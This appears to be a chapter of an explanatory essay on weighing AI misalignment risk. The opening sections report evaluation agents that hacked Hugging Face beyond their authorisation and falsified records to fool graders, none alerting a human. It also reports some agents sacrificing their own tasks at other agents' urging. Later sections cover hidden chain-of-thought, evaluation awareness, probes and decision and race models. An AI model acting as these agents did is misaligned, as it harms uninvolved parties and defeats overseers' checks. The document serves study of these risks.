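The first accounts of the break-in were fairly reassuring. In July, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent and were only trying to solve the evaluation. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been somewhat cautious. On these accounts, the agents had the ordinary goal of passing the test and pursued it much too hard.

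Much of what METR found supports this. The agents focused overwhelmingly on the grader. They falsified records to get past automated checks, and METR found only rare and weak signs of intent to hide anything from people. The trouble also started with agents whose tasks could not be done honestly. If these models had been pursuing a secret aim of their own, one might have expected them to try harder to avoid human attention and to focus less on a test score.

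Other findings are harder to explain as innocent overenthusiasm. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside the task, although Fortune had suggested that the AI didn't know it was hacking. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the exploit was out of scope and carried on because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few held back. One refused to take part, saying the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, which it regarded as social engineering. So the models could apply the relevant rule, but the great majority didn't. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

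Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their own task but might give the others useful information, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters. One reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." An agent whose only goal was to pass its own test would have no reason to do this. One researcher suggested that OpenAI may simply have trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, but METR's terms did not allow it to investigate this.

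Part of the disagreement is about what "misaligned" means. Under Anthropic's definition, knowingly attacking an uninvolved company is misaligned whatever the motive. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) similarly calls the actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had. None of this shows coherent misalignment, in which the model has a stable aim that it would pursue in other settings, such as when building its successor. People usually have coherent misalignment in mind when they imagine an AI takeover.

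The remaining disagreement is about how reassuring the ordinary motive is. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one people will get. A reader replied that the explanation might be simpler, since a system trying very hard to complete a task may find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence the evaluator. The two views are compatible, because a model that does these things for a test score is dangerous if someone gives it a more consequential score to pursue. Developers who train models by scoring them cannot avoid doing that.

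The distinction matters for deciding what to fix. If the problem is misdirected effort, a developer can remove impossible tasks and reward models for admitting failure. If the model has an aim of its own, the same training may mostly teach it when to behave. METR says a full investigation should examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour. The Decoder reported that METR thinks this could take weeks or months. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's six days at OpenAI. OpenAI paused some of its training after the incident without an independent answer to either.

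### Written reasoning

Almost everything investigators know about the agents' motives comes from their *chain of thought*, the text a model writes while working towards its next action. This reasoning can show what actions alone do not, such as whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule. METR found that agents put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning. Its tentative explanation is that OpenAI tries not to train on the reasoning, so the models had not learned to treat it as something a grader might read.

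A model's written reasoning is fragile evidence because training can change what the model writes down. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, 2025). The model kept cheating but largely stopped writing down its plans. A developer can create this pressure unintentionally. According to thezvi, Anthropic disclosed in its August Risk Report that grading had put pressure on its models' reasoning during a substantial amount of training.

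A misaligned model can therefore pass a check of its reasoning because the important part isn't written down. A loyal model can also fail the check if it writes about deception for good reasons, as it must when working on computer security. OpenAI has said that written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence, but the company still depends on it. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes wider monitoring of chains of thought.

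There is also far too much of this evidence for people to read. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These copies made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent disguised a malicious code change as routine diagnostics, and the copy's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the copies lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed.

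### Internal activity

Researchers can also study the numbers inside a network while it runs, rather than what the model writes, which is called *interpretability*. A common method uses probes, like those in the story of Agent-4, to look for activity associated with a concept such as deception or being tested.

Examining a model's internal activity can show that the model registered something it did not mention. Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goal, and Anthropic reports that the model's internal activity indicates awareness at the time that the actions are transgressive. This makes an honest mistake a less likely explanation, but it doesn't show what the model was trying to achieve. In these cases, the apparent purpose was still to finish the user's task.

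Interpretability also allows experiments. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its researchers suppressed internal patterns associated with recognising a scenario as fake, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more. This is better evidence than the blackmail figures that evaluation awareness makes models behave better in tests, because the researchers changed the awareness while keeping the scenario the same.

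A loyal model can set off a probe by working on a subject such as deception, which is why OpenBrain could explain away the alarms about Agent-4. Probes can also miss a misaligned model, because a probe built from known examples of deception may not respond to a form that works differently inside the network. Researchers need examples of the unfamiliar form to check for this. Audits of models with planted aims are useful for that reason, but a planted aim may not resemble one that developed by itself.

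### How Anthropic weighed its evidence in August 2026

A developer eventually has to combine all this into a judgement. Anthropic's August report, 186 pages long, does so in the manner of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe. It covers eight routes to catastrophe, including a model that undermines safety research, plants backdoors in code, corrupts the training data of its successors or copies itself out of the company. As thezvi summarises it, the argument has these main steps:

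- The models probably lack strong covert capabilities. In tests, they are poor at reasoning without writing it down, at leaving things out of their written reasoning and at disguising their actions.
- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.
- Severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed is very unlikely, since it should have shown up somewhere.
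- Anthropic also expects little harm from severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts, but it is less confident of this.
- Monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent most of the harm that remained.

Taken at face value, these steps imply a "very low" risk rating. Anthropic nevertheless raised its rating from "very low" to "low", citing the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

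Anthropic's own tests had given little hint of a change. In April, the company had described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned release so far, while noting that it sometimes used concerning methods to get around obstacles. Mythos 5 scored slightly worse but remained ahead of most earlier Claude models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, found no new concerning properties. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic again cited the increased uncertainty that followed the incidents. It was right to treat the incidents as evidence, because they were different in kind from test results and showed that models could do serious things without the company noticing.

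The blogger thezvi accepts several of the claims and agrees with the higher rating, but thinks Anthropic underestimates the problem of evaluation awareness. Anthropic argues that evaluation awareness only partly undermines the alignment tests. Thezvi objects that it would undermine them most when the model really is dangerously misaligned, which is the case that matters. In the terms of the worked example, a company can't estimate the detection rate for misaligned models from its experience with mostly loyal ones. Context-dependent misalignment poses a similar difficulty, because the context might be that the model is confident no one is testing it, or that it finally has something large to gain.

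The steps also depend on one another. Anthropic acknowledges that if its models had strong covert capabilities, many of the other claims would fail too. But its evidence on covert capabilities comes largely from tests, and a model good at concealment could deliberately do badly on them. Analysis of the models' internal activity gives some independent support for the claim that they lack such capabilities, and thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now.

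Outsiders can do little to check whether the most capable model in the report, which Anthropic calls Model 2, serves its developer. Anthropic rates Model 2 as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intends to use it only inside the company.

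## Weighing the risk of going on against the cost of waiting

In the invented audit example, the model still had about a 5% chance of being misaligned after a clean result. Whether that is low enough to carry on depends on what the company stands to gain, how bad a disaster would be, and what another test would require and reveal.

### Going on, stopping or testing first

Suppose that a developer with no rivals is deciding whether to let a new model build the next one. Going on with a loyal model brings a gain $V$, and going on with a misaligned one brings a loss $L$. Stopping counts as zero. If $p$ is the chance that the model is misaligned, going on is worth $(1-p)V - pL$ on average, which beats stopping when

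$$p < \frac{V}{V+L}.$$

The developer can also pause at a cost $c$, run a test, and go on only if the result is clean. The test flags a misaligned model with probability $s$ and a loyal one, by mistake, with probability $f$. Pausing is then worth $(1-p)(1-f)V - p(1-s)L - c$, which beats going on when

$$p\,s\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,V.$$

The left side is the expected loss that the test prevents. The right side is the loss from pausing plus the expected gain that the developer gives up because of false alarms.

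Suppose going on gains 100 if the model is loyal and loses 1,000 if it is misaligned, and the chance of misalignment is 5%. A test catches 60% of misaligned models and wrongly flags 20% of loyal ones, and pausing to run it loses 5. Going on is then worth 95 − 50 = 45, while pausing to test is worth 76 − 20 − 5 = 51. Going on is better than stopping, because the 5% chance of misalignment is below the break-even chance of 100/1,100, or about 9%, but a developer that compared only those two options would miss the better choice of pausing to test.

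This result holds only if the test differs enough from the first audit that a misaligned model which passed the audit might fail the test, and if the developer would act on an alarm. An alarm would raise the estimated chance of misalignment from 5% to about 14%, well above break-even. If the developer would go on anyway, the pause only leaves it 5 worse off.

### What the answer depends on

Changing one input at a time shows which of them matter most.

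| Change | Going on | Pausing to test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 51 | Pause |
| Chance of misalignment 2.5% | 72.5 | 63 | Go on |
| Chance of misalignment 20% | −120 | −21 | Stop |
| Loss of 500 | 70 | 61 | Go on |
| Loss of 5,000 | −155 | −29 | Stop |
| Test catches only 30% | 45 | 36 | Go on |
| Test wrongly flags 40% | 45 | 32 | Go on |
| Pause costs 10 | 45 | 46 | Pause |

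The chance of misalignment and the size of the resulting loss affect the decision most, because they are multiplied together and serious estimates of each can differ by a factor of ten or more. With the other inputs fixed, pausing is best when the chance of misalignment is between about 4% and 16%. The developer should continue if the chance is lower and stop if it is higher. Doubling the cost of the pause doesn't change which option is best.

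If evaluation awareness halves the test's detection rate, going on becomes the best of the three options, even though the model is no safer than before. The calculation shows only that this test is no longer worth pausing for. At a 10% chance of misalignment, the same fall in detection changes the best choice from pausing to stopping.

Two committee members who accept the same 5% can therefore vote differently. One expects colleagues to catch a misaligned model early and puts the loss at 500, while the other expects permanent loss of control and puts it at 5,000. No audit result will resolve this, because they disagree about what happens after the audit fails. They may also disagree about whose losses count. A company keeps much of the gain, but a disaster falls mostly on people outside it, so a company that counts only its own losses will use a smaller $L$ than the public would.

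Uncertainty about the probability of misalignment is also a reason for caution. Someone who is 90% sure that the probability is 1%, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 50%, should use the average of 5.9%. A committee that considers only its most likely estimate would use 1% and continue development.

### Waiting when a step cannot be undone

The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) studied a similar problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. They considered whether to develop wilderness before anyone knows how much people will value it. Preserved land can still be developed later, but nobody can restore the wilderness once it has been built on. Arrow and Fisher showed that preservation therefore deserves extra weight if people expect to learn more, even when the decision-maker is not averse to risk.

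Economists call this extra weight *quasi-option value*. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. In the worked example, a pause is worth 40 without a test and 51 with one, so the information is worth 11. Investment theorists use a related measure that captures the net value of holding back, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. Here that value is 6, the amount by which pausing beats going on at once.

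The option-value argument for waiting applies only when the outcome is uncertain, the next step is irreversible, and waiting offers a chance to learn. A pause in which nobody learns anything about the model has drawbacks and no option value, so what a company does during a pause matters more than how long the pause lasts.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. The OECD notes that a policy's costs may be as impossible to recover as the benefits it protects, for example when a business has bought equipment with only one use. If people die during a pause from a disease that a later model would have cured, that loss is permanent. Under Arrow and Fisher's argument, waiting has extra value when only going on is irreversible. When waiting is irreversible too, the decision depends on which loss is larger and how quickly the danger of going on can be reduced.

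Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of work. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, proposes that humanity delay launching it as long as another year of safety work raises the chance of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the chance that some other catastrophe strikes in the meantime. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, similarly concludes that delay tends to reduce the total danger if AI is a large part of it, and to increase it if engineered diseases and other technologies are the larger part. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational to accept. He also found that selfish actors would accept more risk than that, so better safety techniques might simply lead them to launch sooner.

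### How much risk growth can justify

These rules leave open how to compare prosperity with survival. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones puts both into one model. The model's AI raises consumption growth to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to use it.

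Society should stop using the AI when the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the annual risk, which here is ten. American policy values a year of life at about $250,000, and consumption per person is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. That is below ten, so some use of the AI is worthwhile. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and eventually the risk is no longer worth taking.

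How soon that happens depends on a parameter, γ (gamma), which measures how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as consumption rises. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The value of life then rises so slowly that society should use the AI for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times higher, and accept a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when consumption is 57% higher and it has accepted a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the threshold is five, which is below today's six, and society should never start. Jones made up both risk figures for illustration, but no real estimate is precise enough to distinguish 1% from 2%.

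In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when society adopts the AI. The highest acceptable risk is $V/(V+L)$ again, where $L$ is everything that life without the AI would have been worth and $V$ is the improvement. Jones also lets the AI halve the death rate, from 1% to 0.5% a year:

| γ | Acceptable risk, faster growth only | Acceptable risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
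| About 1 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

For anyone with a γ of 2 or 3, greater wealth justifies very little risk. Even infinite consumption would raise the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%, because consumption can add only so much well-being. Longer life can justify more risk, because a person who avoids cancer gains years of life, and years of life are what an AI disaster would take away.

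Jones's results also suggest why AI executives and the public might disagree. In slides from November, Jones (2025) wondered whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than the γ of 2 or 3 implies. Poorer people might also accept more risk, because extra consumption would benefit them more.

Giving more weight to future welfare can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, discounting future welfare much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if the AI doesn't change death rates, but raises it from 30% to 91% if the AI halves them. Jones adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live, and longer lives mean more people alive at any time. Someone who doubts that a larger population makes up for a chance of extinction has good reason to reject the 91% figure.

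The model leaves out safety research, and Jones acknowledges that it may be best to delay until further research can no longer reduce the risk. He also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, which many would dispute. Houlden (2024) added pauses and safety progress to the model. According to an August 2025 correction, an error in the original code had affected the results on pausing, and pauses are optimal for some settings under the new code.

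Jones (2025) points out in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, through reduced economic activity, to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% from Covid-19. At the official value of about $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified even without counting the benefits to future generations. Someone can therefore find the risk of continuing AI development acceptable and still think that society spends far too little on reducing it.

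### How much risk longer lives can justify

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose work introduced many people to the dangers of advanced AI, examines the case in which Jones found the most tolerance for risk. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so not building it isn't safe either.

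Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. He assumes that superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching it immediately lengthens the average life unless the chance of killing everyone exceeds 97%. This follows from the first formula in this section, with a gain of 1,360 years and a loss of 40. The threshold is high because the gain is 34 times the loss, compared with a tenth of the loss in the worked example. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the threshold would fall to 33%.

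"Now or never" leaves out the option of making the system safer first. Bostrom therefore lets safety work reduce an initial risk $p_0$ at a continuous rate $r$, while people die at a rate $m_0$ before the launch and $m_1$ after a successful one. The best time to launch is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\ln\left(\frac{p_0(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

or immediately if the expression in brackets is 1 or less. With an initial risk of 50%, the formula recommends waiting about nine years if safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, four years if it removes half, and less than two if it removes 90%. If it removes only 1%, the formula recommends launching at once, because waiting costs lives and achieves almost nothing. In the nine-year case, the launch still carries a 19% chance of killing everyone.

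Bostrom's refinements change these dates but not the general pattern. Discounting later years and disliking gambles with one's life usually lengthen the wait, while the prospect of a better life mostly shortens it. He takes his measure of risk aversion from studies of how people value extra years of life. Those studies concern ordinary human lifespans, so they are weak evidence about how people would gamble for 1,400 years.

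He also divides the wait into the time before AGI exists and the time between building it and deploying it widely. Safety work should be most productive just after researchers have the real system to study, and slow down once they have solved the easier problems. In many scenarios, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years. This supports halting when a company has built a powerful model that may be misaligned. But some of the expected progress comes from using the system to speed up safety research, and a misaligned system might sabotage that work.

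Bostrom's final model adds safety tests. The system's true risk starts at one of seven levels between 1% and 99%. The tests are crude, but the system fails each one with a probability equal to its remaining risk, so a system with an 80% chance of causing catastrophe fails 80% of the time. The best plan is then to launch sooner after passes and later after failures, rather than on a fixed date. If a system recognized the tests and behaved better during them (evaluation awareness), its failure rate would understate its risk, and repeated passes would lead developers following this plan to launch too early. Bostrom adds that tests are useful only if decision-makers let the results change what they do.

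### Objections to Bostrom's case

In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, critics focused on the choice to count only people alive now. One said that this framework settles the answer in advance, since human extinction is acceptable in the model if living people gain enough. Bostrom replied that he considers the framework one part of a reasonable view, not a complete morality, and that governments in practice mostly serve their existing citizens. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to whether there are any.

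Another objection applies even if only living people count. Many of them want their children to flourish and humanity to continue, and the model leaves most of this out. Bostrom argues that people's wish to protect their children roughly balances their wish to save their parents. This argument does not address the wish for humanity to survive, which he thinks belongs in a different analysis.

Some commenters thought the worst outcome in the model was too mild. Bostrom's central calculation treats a failed launch as death, but a few powerful people might use AI to dominate everyone else permanently. A terrible enough life would be worse than death, so $L$ could be much larger than 40 lost years. Others asked why medicine without superintelligence gets so little attention. Bostrom agreed that progress on longevity would justify waiting longer, and his paper models a sharp fall in death rates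 before launch but does not estimate how likely that is.

In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. One LessWrong commenter predicted that readers would ignore the paper's qualifications. *Import AI 445* (Clark 2026), a newsletter by an Anthropic co-founder, headed its summary "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it", although it added that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

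The objections are to the assumptions behind the calculation rather than the arithmetic. The paper's strongest point is that stopping would also lead to deaths, so a case for an indefinite halt has to count them. The 97% figure is much less useful because it assumes that survivors would be nearly immortal, that later generations carry no weight, and that no outcome is worse than death.

### Who has to prove what

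When nobody can agree on the inputs, the decision depends heavily on whether a developer must show that going on is safe or its critics must show that it is dangerous. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, faced an extreme version of this question. The physicist Edward Teller had suggested that the heat of an explosion might start a runaway fusion reaction in the atmosphere. According to Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he took the problem to colleagues including Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division.

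The physicists concluded that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin explained why in a 1946 report, a year after the first test. A runaway reaction would have to produce energy faster than the burning air lost it as radiation. Even under generous assumptions about how readily nitrogen would react, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at extreme temperatures, however, which was the one "disquieting feature" of the result, in words quoted by Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their point that only bombs far larger than any then under consideration could reach such temperatures. The three physicists still wanted further work, because the argument was complex and lacked a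 satisfactory experimental basis.

Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly set a limit on the acceptable risk. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* traces the story to a 1959 magazine article, which said Compton would proceed only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million. Scientific American gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The 1946 report gives its margin as a ratio of energies, not a probability, so it cannot confirm either number. Bethe dismissed the idea that the bomb could destroy the world as "incredibly impossible".

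If Compton did set a limit of three in a million, he put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to go ahead. By the break-even formula, that limit implies he considered the loss about 330,000 times as large as the gain. Jones and Bostrom reach limits between about 2% and 97% because they weigh disaster against large benefits to the people taking the risk and put a much lower value on what humanity would lose.

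AI developers cannot yet make a calculation like the one about the atmosphere. Teller and his colleagues knew the main ways in which air loses energy, and could check that even unfavourable assumptions left a margin of safety. Nobody has an equivalent theory of how training produces a model's aims. With evidence this weak, the outcome can depend entirely on who must prove what. A developer that had to prove the risk was below three in a million would have to stop, while critics who had to prove it was above 9% would usually fail.

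There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the developer, which has the best access to the evidence, collects much of the gain, and might make a mistake that can't be reversed. The strongest argument against always requiring proof is Bostrom's, that people also die while they wait for it. The standard can instead vary with the step. A developer should need much less proof to study a model in isolation, which it can stop doing at any time, than to let that model train its successor.

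## How competition changes the decision

In the worked example, a developer with no rivals did slightly better by pausing to test its model (51) than by continuing immediately (45). If there is a rival, it might finish development first, and neither figure includes that outcome.

### A second developer

Suppose the rival's model also has a 5% chance of being misaligned. A disaster is still worth −1,000 to the first developer if the rival causes it. If the rival succeeds, the first developer gets a share of the benefits worth 20, instead of the 100 it would get from its own success. Losing to the rival then has an expected value of 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000, or −31.

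If continuing development guaranteed victory, pausing and then winning would be worth 6 more than continuing and 82 more than losing. Continuing would then be the better choice once the pause gave the rival more than about a 7% chance (6/82) of winning.

Usually the rival might win even if the developer goes on. Write $w$ for the developer's chance of winning if it goes on and $w'$ for its chance if it pauses. $G$, $P$ and $R$ are the values of winning without a pause, winning after one, and losing. Pausing is better when

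$$\frac{w'}{w} > \frac{G-R}{P-R} = \frac{76}{82} \approx 0.93.$$

If the rival would win 30% of the time even without a pause, pausing remains the better choice until it raises the rival's chance to about 35%. The developer's chance would then have fallen from 70% to about 65%. The stronger rival reduces the value of continuing from 45 to 22, but it also reduces the value of pausing, so the choice hardly changes. The decision depends on how much the pause adds to the rival's chance, so the strength of competitors alone is not a reason to continue.

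The next table returns to the case where going on makes victory certain, and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Value of losing to the rival | Chance of losing at which the pause stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| None | −31 | 7% |
| Rival's chance of disaster 2% | −0.4 | 12% |
| Rival's chance of disaster 20% | −184 | 3% |
| Rival's success worth 60 | 7 | 14% |
| Developer's own chance of misalignment 10% | −31 | 64% |
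| Both chances 10% | −82 | 34% |

A more careless rival strengthens the case for continuing, but doubt about the developer's own model matters far more. If the chance that the model is misaligned rises from 5% to 10%, continuing is worth −10 and pausing is worth 27, so the developer can accept a large risk of losing to the rival to run the test.

These figures overstate the value of pausing in one respect. They count stopping after an alarm as zero, as in the example without rivals, but a developer that stops may let the other company win the race. The test raises an alarm 22% of the time. If the rival won in all those cases, pausing would be worth about 44 instead of 51, and continuing would be very slightly better even if the developer lost no ground during the pause.

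### How a race wears safety down

The analysis so far has treated the rival's carelessness as a fixed number, but in a real race, each developer's caution depends on what it expects the others to do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this.

In the model, each of $n$ teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$. Each team chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ stands for enmity. At $e=1$, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

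Armstrong and his co-authors look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing its own choice alone. Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams choose the same $s$, and each wins with probability $1/n$. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by $\mu$, and each extra win is worth $se$ to it. It also adds that much risk to the $1/n$ of races it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when gain and loss balance:

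$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac{1}{n},\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s=1$ if the formula gives more than 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap $\Delta$ between the best two matters. To overtake, the runner-up must set its safety at least $\Delta$ below the leader's. It then succeeds with probability $s-\Delta$, whereas losing to a leader with safety $s$ is worth $(1-e)s$. The two are equal at $s=\Delta/e$, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. In this model, a leader is careful because it is far ahead, not because of its character.

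With $\mu=2$ and $e=1$, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually raise the risk because the top two are closer in capability. With five teams instead of two, the average gap between them falls from a third of the range of capability to a sixth. Information also raises the risk, because a team that can see a rival just behind it, or knows that it is weak, has a reason to cut corners. Both results have exceptions. For example, if teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than cutting corners, extra teams lower the risk, since the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners. With two teams and full information, halving the enmity between them cuts the risk from 42% to 23%.

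These percentages are not forecasts. They depend on the assumption that each added unit of safety reduces capability by exactly one unit, and nobody has measured the real ratio.

### What rivals know about each other

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. If two states have scores $k_1$ and $k_2$, the first wins with probability

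$$\frac{\exp(mk_1)}{\exp(mk_1)+\exp(mk_2)},$$

where $m$ is the *decisiveness* of the race. At $m=0$ the race is a coin toss, so nobody gains by cutting corners. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 62% of the time at $m=5$ and 88% at $m=20$. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small sacrifice of safety buys a larger chance of victory.

The effect of information on safety depends on decisiveness and enmity. When decisiveness is low, it is safer for both states to know how their capabilities compare, because a state that is far behind sees that racing is hopeless. When decisiveness and enmity are both high, states that know they are close cut corners on safety. Under one set of assumptions with high enmity, this knowledge starts to make the race more dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6.

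Two Cold War cases offer some support for both effects. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, so an honest Soviet count might have prevented much of the race. The launch of Sputnik, however, intensified competition by proving how close the two space programmes were, and the United States launched its own satellite within four months. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases are not a test of it.

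AI that helps build better AI probably makes the race more decisive, since a developer can use a small lead to gain a bigger one. If so, Anthropic had more than a commercial reason to redact the details of its speedup from METR's review. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make agreement between teams harder.

Another 2023 result is that if the eventual loser can also cause a disaster during the race, all competitors become less careful, because each benefits less from its own precautions. This applies to AI development. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during tests, before any developer had won the race.

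### Whether states have to race

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that it is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will.

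They reach this conclusion from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race. Those people assume that the first state with superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put survival first. On these assumptions, a racing state has to get past three dangers:

- Its rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack before it was finished. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war.
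- A decisive advantage requires AI to improve so fast that others cannot keep up, which also leaves little time to learn how to control it.
- Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over their own country.

The rival is racing because it knows what superintelligence could do, so ignorance would not keep it from attacking. It might hold off if it expected to win, but then the race would be close and leave no time for safety.

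In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better bet for a state that thinks the other is more than 11% likely to hold back too. This is why Katzke and Futerman think imperfect monitoring of an agreement could be enough. But the 11% follows from the value of 10 for mutual restraint, which they simply chose.

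The same paper explains why a rational state might still race. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States abstains. If it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction, it will build, because building carries the smaller risk. This calculation treats China's behaviour as fixed. If China would hold back once it was sure that the United States had, the 20% risk would largely disappear. The calculation also assumes that defeat is as bad as extinction, which Arthur Compton rejected even when the rival was Nazi Germany.

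The two-developer example can be either kind of dilemma. Suppose the developers are evenly matched, and each wins half the time if both go on or both pause. Going on is then worth 7 to each. If both pause and test, each gets 23, because a tested rival is also less dangerous. A developer that goes on while the other pauses gains a head start, which adds some percentage points to its 50% chance of winning:

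- If the head start adds less than about 4 points, each should pause whatever the other does.
- If it adds between 4 and 6 points, each should do what the other does, which is a trust dilemma.
- If it adds more than 6 points, each should go on whatever the other does, and both end up with 7 when they could have had 23.

If each model instead has a 10% chance of being misaligned, a developer whose rival pauses does better by pausing too, however large a head start it gives up, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman are therefore right if the danger is great enough, and the disagreement about what kind of game developers are playing is mostly a disagreement about the risk.

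*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), reaches a similar result for two superpowers. Each state chooses whether to pause or race. The researchers assume that a race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, based loosely on surveys of researchers in the field. When the states are nearly equal, both usually race. As the harm from losing control rises, the game becomes a trust dilemma and then one in which both pause. In another case, the leader pauses but the laggard keeps racing because it sees a chance to catch up.

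The four models differ mainly in these assumptions:

| | What the players choose | What decides the winner | Disaster compared with losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Any level of safety | The highest score | As bad or somewhat worse |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Any level of safety | Score and luck | As bad or somewhat worse |
| Katzke and Futerman | Race or cooperate | Reaching superintelligence first | Equally bad |
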